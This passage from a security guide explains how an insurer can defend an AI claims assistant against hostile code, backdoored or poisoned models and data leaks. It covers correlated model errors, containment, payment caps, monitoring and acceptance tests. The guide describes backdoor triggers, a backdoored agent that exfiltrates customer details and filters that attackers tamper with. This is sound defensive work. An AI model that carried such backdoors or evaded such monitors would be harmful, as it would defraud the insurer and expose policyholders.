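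The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be the cost of writing a program several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and that people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again. But if one language model writes every version, it may make the same mistake in each.

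### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so shared training data may not explain all of this agreement.

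Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. An insurer that buys the best model from each of three leading suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

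9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With this average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide only about 2.6 effective votes. The nine models together were right on 72.0% of the main test, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other tests, the best model beat the nine together by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' "errors" are reasonable judgements, but a separate test on choosing the better of two answers also gave about two effective votes.

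Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions (5.2%), more than the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. With so few questions, the true rate is uncertain, and an error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers.

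The accuracy of a second model can matter more than where it comes from. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models both accept a false statement:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one test, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. If both models accept 10% of false statements, the lower correlation would reduce the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. A second model from the same family that accepts only 5% would reduce it to 2.9%. In the actual tests, pairing different families lowered joint errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements, and slightly raised them with another.

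Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require the correct answers to be known. The insurer could ask both models whether the damage happened before the policy began, and then whether it happened on or after that date. If both models say yes both times, they share an error. In the experiments, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after the researchers corrected for a general tendency to say yes. It can't detect the error if both models consistently reverse the dates.

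These studies all measured ordinary mistakes. Two models can both misread a difficult policy clause without sharing a backdoor, so adding a second model may protect better against deliberate tampering than against ordinary mistakes. That depends mainly on whether both models derive from the same earlier model.

### Different names, same ancestor

Thousands of models with different names are built on a few base models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted new fine-tuned versions and other adaptations of about 1,500 leading open models on Hugging Face. The share built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share built on Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

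If the insurer had picked three of these new models at random in February 2026, the chance that at least two came from Qwen would have been 77%:

3 × 0.69² × 0.31 + 0.69³ ≈ 0.77

Two of the three would not necessarily share a backdoor. Qwen is a family of more than 460 models, according to Fortune (2026), and tampering with one might not affect the others. Counts of Qwen's descendants vary. Alibaba told Fortune there were over 300,000, while Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, in a report quoted by Constellation Research.

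*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied the records and descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that models in the same family shared more traits than unrelated ones. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

Buying from companies in different countries may not help either. Most American open models with over 100 billion parameters build on Chinese ones, according to a summary by baeke.info (2026). A supplier may not mention where its model came from. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no public statement linking the two. That doesn't prove a common origin, but a customer considering both models should ask the suppliers whether they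 have one.

The insurer should list each candidate's base model, main data suppliers and serving software. It should then run the candidates on several hundred claims with known answers and count how often each pair makes the same mistake. To protect against a backdoor, it should count two models that share a base model as one.

### What more suppliers cost

Voting among several suppliers' models can protect the insurer's decisions, but it makes a data leak more likely if every supplier receives full claims. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year, independently of the others. With three suppliers, the chance that attackers compromise at least two, enough to control a majority, is about 0.12%. The chance that they compromise at least one, enough to expose policyholders' data, is 5.9%, nearly three times the risk with a single supplier.

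Hostile code creates the same problem. If three models run on one server and one contains malware, the malware may be able to change the other two models' answers, so the insurer would need to run them on separate machines. NCSC-NZ warns that additional components increase a system's attack surface unless the organisation verifies and installs them securely. It also expects organisations to identify each supplier's subcontractors, examine how the supplier handles data and keep monitoring its security. A small team that could do this properly for one supplier might do it only superficially for three.

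Splitting the data into 50 parts adds little computation to training, because each record still goes into only one model, but each new claim has to pass through all 50 models. The extra computation is manageable for small classifiers but heavy for models with 8 billion parameters.

Staff time is often the largest cost because someone has to investigate the disagreements. The table shows the common-cause example applied to 1,000 yes-or-no decisions a day, assuming that a claims handler always finds the right answer.

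| Arrangement | Wrong decisions that nobody catches | Claims a person must check |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 50 | 0 |
| Three models, majority decides | 15 | 0 |
| Two models, person settles disagreements | 12 | 77 |
| Three models, person settles disagreements | 10 | 115 |

Two models and a claims handler miss fewer errors than three models voting without a handler. At three minutes per claim, the handler would need almost four hours a day. Adding a third model would take nearly two more hours of the handler's time and catch only one or two more errors.

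Some safety systems treat disagreement similarly. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. The insurer could similarly hold the payment until a person has read the claim.

### When one supplier is better

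One well-checked supplier is better than three if the insurer's main worry is a leak, if the alternatives share a base model, or if the insurer has time to vet only one properly. One model is also better if the others are much less accurate, because they may outvote the best model when it is right. For free-form summaries, comparing several versions would take so much work that the insurer should normally use one model and have staff check the important facts against the original documents.

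A second model is worth having for decisions with only a few possible answers where mistakes are serious, such as whether to pay a large claim automatically. It could be the small classifier described earlier rather than a model from another AI company. Because the classifier is trained from random weights, it would share no inherited backdoor with the assistant, though poisoned claims could affect both if they learned from the same records. The insurer could reduce that risk by splitting the classifier's training records into 50 parts by contributor, training a separate classifier on each part, and sending a claim to a person when the classifiers' vote is close.

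## Combining the measures into layers and testing the result

The insurer could follow all the advice so far and still run something hostile, because every check misses some faults. Defence in depth means designing the system on the assumption that some faults will get through. For each harm, the designer asks what prevents it, what would reveal it if prevention failed, and what would limit the damage if nobody noticed. If the answer to any of these questions is "nothing", the next safeguard should fill that gap.

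| Harm | What prevents it | What would reveal it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile code | Weights-only files, pinned packages, a week's wait before routine updates | A test run on an isolated machine with fake keys | No real keys on the machine, few outgoing connections |
| Hidden backdoor | The original developer's release, a cap on each contributor's records | A trigger scan, or disagreement with a separately trained classifier | No power to pay claims, approval by someone who reads the original documents |
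| Leaked private data | Removing identifiers, training only on the summaries | Invented phone numbers that come out in a leakage test | Private weights, limits on requests, access to one claim at a time |

The safeguards in the last column work even if nobody knows how the attack began. Hostile code can't steal passwords from a server that holds none, whether the code arrived in a package, a model folder or a dataset.

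### The six measures against the three harms

The next table shows what each of the six commonly recommended measures does about each harm.

| Measure | Hostile code | Hidden backdoor | Leaked private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered and diverse defences | Limits what the code can reach | A second model may disagree; a person can stop a bad decision | Limits what one break-in exposes, but each extra supplier that sees the data adds risk |
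| In-house architecture and training | Avoids code in a downloaded model folder, but not in frameworks | Avoids inherited backdoors, but not poisoned data | Keeps records away from an outside trainer, though the model can still leak them |
| Trusted data sources | Makes a booby-trapped dataset less likely | Makes poisoning less likely | Helps only if the supplier also handles private records |
| Profiling datasets | Quarantine catches datasets that need their own program to load | Catches crude poison and misses most subtle poison | Finds personal data before training |
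| Updating dependencies | Closes known flaws, but can bring in a hostile release | **Empty** | Closes known flaws that thieves use |
| Re-training on private data | **Empty** | Often weakens a backdoor, but does not reliably remove it | **Empty**, and it adds a new way to leak |

An insurer that only updated its packages and fine-tuned a public model would have no defence against a backdoor except the fine-tuning, whose effect is uncertain. It would also have trained the model on its policyholders' details without doing anything to stop the model from revealing them.

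The defences against backdoors are the weakest of the three sets, even though the backdoor column has only one empty cell. For the other two harms, some precautions block a route completely. A file that holds only numbers can't run code when it loads, and a model can't memorise a phone number that someone removed before training. No comparable precaution exists for backdoors, because a few hundred documents can plant one and no inspection can prove that a model has none. The insurer should therefore defend against backdoors mainly by limiting what the running assistant can do.

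### Containing the running system

Containment starts with least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. The assistant needs to read the claim that a handler has open and draft a summary, but not to search other claims, send email or make payments. ETSI requires least privilege for any AI system that interacts with other systems, and also tells developers to manage the risk from unused features. If the insurer's model can read images but the assistant handles only text, the insurer should switch image input off.

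The server should be able to connect only to a short list of addresses, such as the claims database and the log store. If the insurer had used one of the backdoored shop agents described earlier, which sent customers' details to an outside server, this rule would have blocked the transfer and logged the attempt. The rule can't block information that leaves through a permitted route, such as a policyholder's address in a reply to the wrong customer.

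The Coalition for Secure AI suggests API profiling as another safeguard. While training and testing the model, the team records which operations the software normally performs. A monitor later raises an alarm if the software does something new, such as opening a file it has never needed. This suits a summarising assistant because its normal behaviour varies little. However, a backdoored model that falsely writes "the damage is consistent with the claim" performs the same operations as an untampered one, so the monitor would not detect it.

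A person should approve any action that would be costly to reverse. Suppose the insurer later lets the assistant approve claims under $500 on its own. With 1,000 claims a day, a fraudster with a reliable trigger and enough false accounts could in theory take:

1,000 × $500 = $500,000 a day

If the insurer also caps total automatic payments at $10,000 a day, and takes ten days to notice, it can lose at most $100,000. The cap limits the loss from any trigger, including one that no scanner could find. But the payment system has to enforce the cap, because a backdoored model can ignore an instruction in its prompt.

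Human approval is also weaker than it looks if the handler reads only the assistant's summary. If the summary omits the sentence showing that the policy had lapsed, the handler will approve the claim for the same reason the model did. For large payments, the handler should read the original documents before seeing the summary.

ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do. For each request, the insurer should record the input, the output, the model's hash, the version of the chat template and the name of anyone who approved an action. If somebody later reports that "quillomar" is a trigger, the insurer can search the logs for it and reopen the affected claims. It can also block the word immediately, a step that Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre recommend for known triggers. Blocking it gives the insurer time to replace the model, though a similar spelling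 may still set off the backdoor. The logs will contain private claims, so they need their own access limits and a deletion date, and the assistant's server should be able to add entries but not change them.

The insurer also needs an earlier version of the assistant to return to. ETSI recommends that operators should be able to restore a "known good state", which for the assistant means the weights, template, packages and settings that worked together on a given date. Restoring last month's version is sensible after a bad package update, but it doesn't help if the base model turns out to have a backdoor, because last month's version came from the same model. Handlers would then have to write summaries themselves, so they should do this for a day every few months to keep the skill.

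Continuous monitoring also has some theoretical support. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for monitoring and updating AI systems continuously. The insurer would need monitoring anyway, because it can't test the system in advance on every claim it will receive.

### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

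Designers often estimate the strength of several layers by multiplying their miss rates. If two screens each miss 10% of poisoned records, this gives a combined miss rate of 1%. The correct formula for three layers is

P(all miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁, M₂)

where Mᵢ means that layer i misses the fault, and the bar means "given that". P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that layer 2 misses a fault that layer 1 has already missed. It equals layer 2's ordinary miss rate only if the two layers fail independently, and, as the earlier comparison of language models showed, they often have a common cause of failure.

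Suppose the insurer has two screens that both look for unusual words. It plants 200 harmless test records, and each screen misses 20. A poisoned record made of ordinary words can get past both, so the second screen also misses 16 of the 20 that the first missed:

0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

Together the two screens miss 8%, eight times the 1% estimated by multiplying their separate miss rates. The second screen looked excellent on its own but caught only a fifth of what the first had missed.

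Now suppose the insurer replaces the second screen with a cruder check of something else, such as whether a named employee logged each change to a record. If this check misses 30% of the test records regardless of their wording, the combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, which is lower than with the original second screen even though the new check is worse on its own.

Screens that work in different ways can still miss the same poisoned records. The word-frequency check and the language-model judge that Draganov and colleagues tried each caught all the crude poison but at most 6% of the subtle kind. On an equal mix of the two, each screen would miss at least 47%. At least 44% would get past both, because together the screens could catch no more than 12% of the subtle records. Multiplying the two 47% miss rates would put that share at only 22%.

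To measure this, the insurer has to run every screen on every test record and note which screens caught it, because two separate totals are not enough. Small tests also leave a lot of doubt. If a screen misses 16 of 20 records, its true miss rate on such records could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. And a test made up of the insurer's own imitations gives little evidence of how the screens would perform against an attacker who has the same screens and can keep rewriting a record until it passes them all.

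### Every safeguard has a supplier

Each scanner, filter and monitor adds another component that someone else made. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an attacker who controlled an input or output filter could switch off its protection for chosen users or queries while it appeared to work normally for everyone else. Security tools can also give attackers access to other software, as happened when LiteLLM was attacked through the scanner Trivy.

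The insurer can compare the risk a tool adds with the risk it removes. Suppose hostile packages that get past the existing checks cause an incident in 2% of years. A scanner that catches half of them removes one percentage point of risk. If the scanner has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an incident itself, it is clearly worth having. A second scanner of the same kind might catch only a tenth of what remains. It would then remove 0.1 points of risk and add 0.1, so the insurer would pay for it and gain nothing. These rates are invented, but as the insurer adds tools, the benefit of each new one shrinks while the risk it brings stays about the same.

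Scanners do less harm if they run with read-only access, no keys and no network connection. But many commercial scanners need to send results to their maker, so the insurer should ask exactly what they send before letting them read claims.

### Bills of materials

The insurer needs a bill of materials to find a compromised component quickly. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's version for AI has seven groups of entries, covering the record itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) count 48 fields. They object that a list of "minimum" elements can't serve as a minimum if none are mandatory, and that some fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

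Friedman and Leiserson propose a shorter list as a starting point. It records each model's name, version, identifiers, hash, licence, supplier and original developer, the models it came from, and links to its documentation. The list for datasets is similar but also records how sensitive the data is. The insurer should add which machines each component runs on and when the component arrived, because it will need this information first after an attack.

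Some entries will stay blank, often including the origin of the training data for the most widely used models, because many of the largest AI companies treat that data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson want organisations to record such gaps as "known unknowns", and CISA now asks for the same in ordinary software bills of materials. Marking a blank "supplier refused to say" is useful because, after a report of poisoned data, the insurer will know which suppliers to call.

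Even a complete bill can't show what a system is doing at a given moment, particularly if the system fetches documents or calls outside tools. A bill also gives no protection if nobody opens it after an audit. The G7 group says a bill is not sufficient by itself and should feed into tools that check for known flaws, such as the insurer's daily alerts.

In June 2026 Friedman and Leiserson described practical use of AI bills of materials as "nascent", although several companies sold tools for making them, at least two open-source projects existed, and more than one major contractor claimed to keep them internally. This adoption does not show that the bills make incidents fewer or shorter. Regulation may increase adoption. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. The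 requirement probably doesn't cover an insurer that builds an assistant for its own staff, but it does cover many of the insurer's software suppliers, and the insurer can ask them for a copy.

### What the standards require

ETSI's standard gives the clearest list of duties. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations:

| ETSI requires | ETSI recommends |
|---|---|
| An inventory of assets and how they connect | The ability to restore a known good state |
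| Tested plans for handling incidents and recovering from them | Independent security testers with relevant AI skills |
| Separate environments for development and tuning | Checking logs for unexpected behaviour over time |
| Hashes for model components that a developer releases | Full security tests after each major update |

The required inventory is close to a bill of materials, though ETSI prescribes no format. ETSI also warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation applies controls. An insurer that meets every requirement therefore still cannot claim that its model is free of backdoors.

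SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, is narrower and covers how a developer turns source code into a released package. At build level 1, the developer publishes a record of how it built the package. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs that record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents the build steps from accessing the signing key. Such a record could have exposed LiteLLM's hostile releases in March 2026, but not the one in October, which came from the genuine build system. The build levels also don't test whether the training data was sound.

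American standards for AI systems are less complete. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) outlines a series of "overlays" that adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. One volume would cover organisations that adapt a generative model, as the insurer does. NIST planned to publish the first drafts by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. On 20 October, the project's page listed only a concept paper and an outline. NIST had renamed the page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because an executive order of 29 September told American agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In November, NIST published a draft update of its catalogue of attacks, now focused on AI agents, and invited comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

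The insurer shouldn't wait for the overlays. It can use ETSI's requirements as a checklist now and add the American controls when they appear.

### Choosing layers to match means and stakes

How many layers an organisation needs depends on how much damage a failure would do and who will maintain the layers. A layer that nobody maintains is often worse than none, because people still rely on it.

Suppose an insurance broker with five staff, one of whom can spend half a day a week on computers, wants help drafting emails to customers. It should first decide that the AI assistant will only write drafts and a person will send them, which costs nothing and limits the harm from any later failure. Next, it should buy the assistant from one established supplier, after asking whether the supplier trains on customers' text and how soon it reports a break-in. Staff should leave out names and policy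 numbers where they can. Finally, the broker should list the few components it uses on one page, turn on automatic updates for its computers and keep the assistant's account separate from its other systems.

The broker leaves out in-house training, fine-tuning, dataset profiling and a second model. It has no training data to profile, and it could not maintain a model server safely in half a day a week. Because it buys a service, it must trust the supplier completely with whatever its staff type, but a neglected server of its own would probably be riskier.

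The insurer has more to lose and a few engineers. It should work in this order:

1. **Set the limits.** The assistant reads one claim at a time and drafts a summary. It can't make payments or reach the internet.
2. **Prepare the software.** Engineers pin every package by hash, install from a private mirror and create the bill of materials as they go.
3. **Get the model.** They download an 8-billion-parameter model from its original developer in safetensors format, check the signature and template, and load it on an isolated machine.
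4. **Prepare the records.** They remove identifiers, profile the 20,000 claims and have handlers read a sample. They buy no outside summaries unless the vendor can show who wrote each one.
5. **Fine-tune and test.** They train only on the summaries that staff wrote, then test for leaks, lost refusals and changes from the base model.
6. **Start small.** Ten handlers use the assistant for a month while the others work as before.
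7. **Add a second opinion.** Before any automatic payments, a small classifier trained from random weights checks the decisions, and a person settles disagreements.

The limits come first because they protect the insurer even if it makes mistakes in the later steps. Two engineers could probably finish the first six steps in about three months.

The insurer does not train a general model from scratch, because that would cost too much and still rely on web text. It does not use several models for summaries, because it is hard to combine prose answers by voting. It also skips differential privacy while only claims staff use the assistant. If customers could use it, the insurer would need to revisit these choices, starting with differential privacy.

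Suppose a water company wants AI to forecast demand so that it can schedule its pumps. A failure could harm people who have never heard of the system. The company should start by protecting the physical equipment. A separate controller with fixed limits on pressure and tank levels should reject unsafe settings, regardless of their source. An operator should approve each schedule, and data should leave the control network through a device that physically prevents traffic from coming back in.

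The water company then trains a small forecasting model from random weights on its own sensor readings, which costs little because the task is narrow. It compares each forecast with one from a plain formula, such as demand on the same day last week, and an operator investigates large differences. The formula is less accurate, but it has no training data to poison. Someone who tampers with the sensors could still distort both forecasts, so operators should check some readings by hand. The company should also hire independent testers and practise running the pumps without the model.

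The water company keeps language models, cloud services and automatic updates off its control network. Updates can wait for weeks of testing because attackers can't reach the machines from the internet. If staff want a chatbot for searching manuals, it should run on the office network with no path to the pumps. The company should still demand bills of materials from its suppliers. *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the security information-sharing body for water utilities, describes them as useful for managing flaws, assessing risk and responding to incidents.

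### Acceptance tests

The insurer can test its layers before an attacker does. Four exercises cover most of the testing it needs, and each gives an unambiguous result.

For the "are we affected?" test, a manager names a component without warning and asks which machines have it, since when, and which keys those machines could access. The components named should include an indirect package, a dataset, the base model's exact revision and something the insurer has never used. In October 2026, an insurer that heard about the malicious LiteLLM release when PyPI removed it would have had less than three hours before the attacker began trying stolen cloud credentials. The engineers should therefore get one hour to answer. The bill of materials fails the test if they have to log in to each server to find out.

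For the rebuild test, an engineer who didn't build the assistant gets an empty machine, the verified copies of each part and the written instructions. The assistant should be running again within one working day, and every downloaded file should match its recorded hash. If the engineer also repeats the fine-tuning, the team should compare the old and new models' test results, because the new weights probably won't match the old ones exactly. This exercise tends to expose a missing file, or a setting that only one person knew about.

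For the planted-fault test, an engineer adds harmless faults to a copy of the system: a model that answers with a nonsense sentence when its input contains an invented word, a package that tries to contact a harmless address, and a summary with the wrong amount. The team records which layer detects each fault. It should then switch off the layers that caught faults and repeat the test, because faults caught early don't reach the later layers. Even if the layers catch all of 20 planted faults, the true miss rate for similar faults could still be about 14%. Afterwards, the engineer deletes the copy and uses the hashes to confirm that nothing from it reached the real system.

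For the credential test, the team pretends that every key accessible from one server has been exposed, and replaces them all using the same steps as in a real incident. The most dangerous keys should be revoked within 90 minutes of the team confirming that the insurer is affected. The first rehearsal will probably break something, so the insurer should hold it on a quiet morning with the suppliers' phone numbers at hand.

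The American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommend similar work for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, which may also apply to companies that use such agents. These include validating the monitors themselves, and verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work after an incident. After a real attack, the insurer should likewise repeat the planted-fault test on the repaired system, including a fault like the one that got through, and restart the assistant only when some layer catches that fault.

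The insurer should repeat all four exercises every year, and also repeat the planted-fault test whenever it changes the base model. After a failed exercise, it should name someone to fix the problem, set a deadline and run the exercise again. If the insurer fails the credential or rebuild test twice, it should take the assistant out of service until it passes, because it has no reliable way to recover from an attack.
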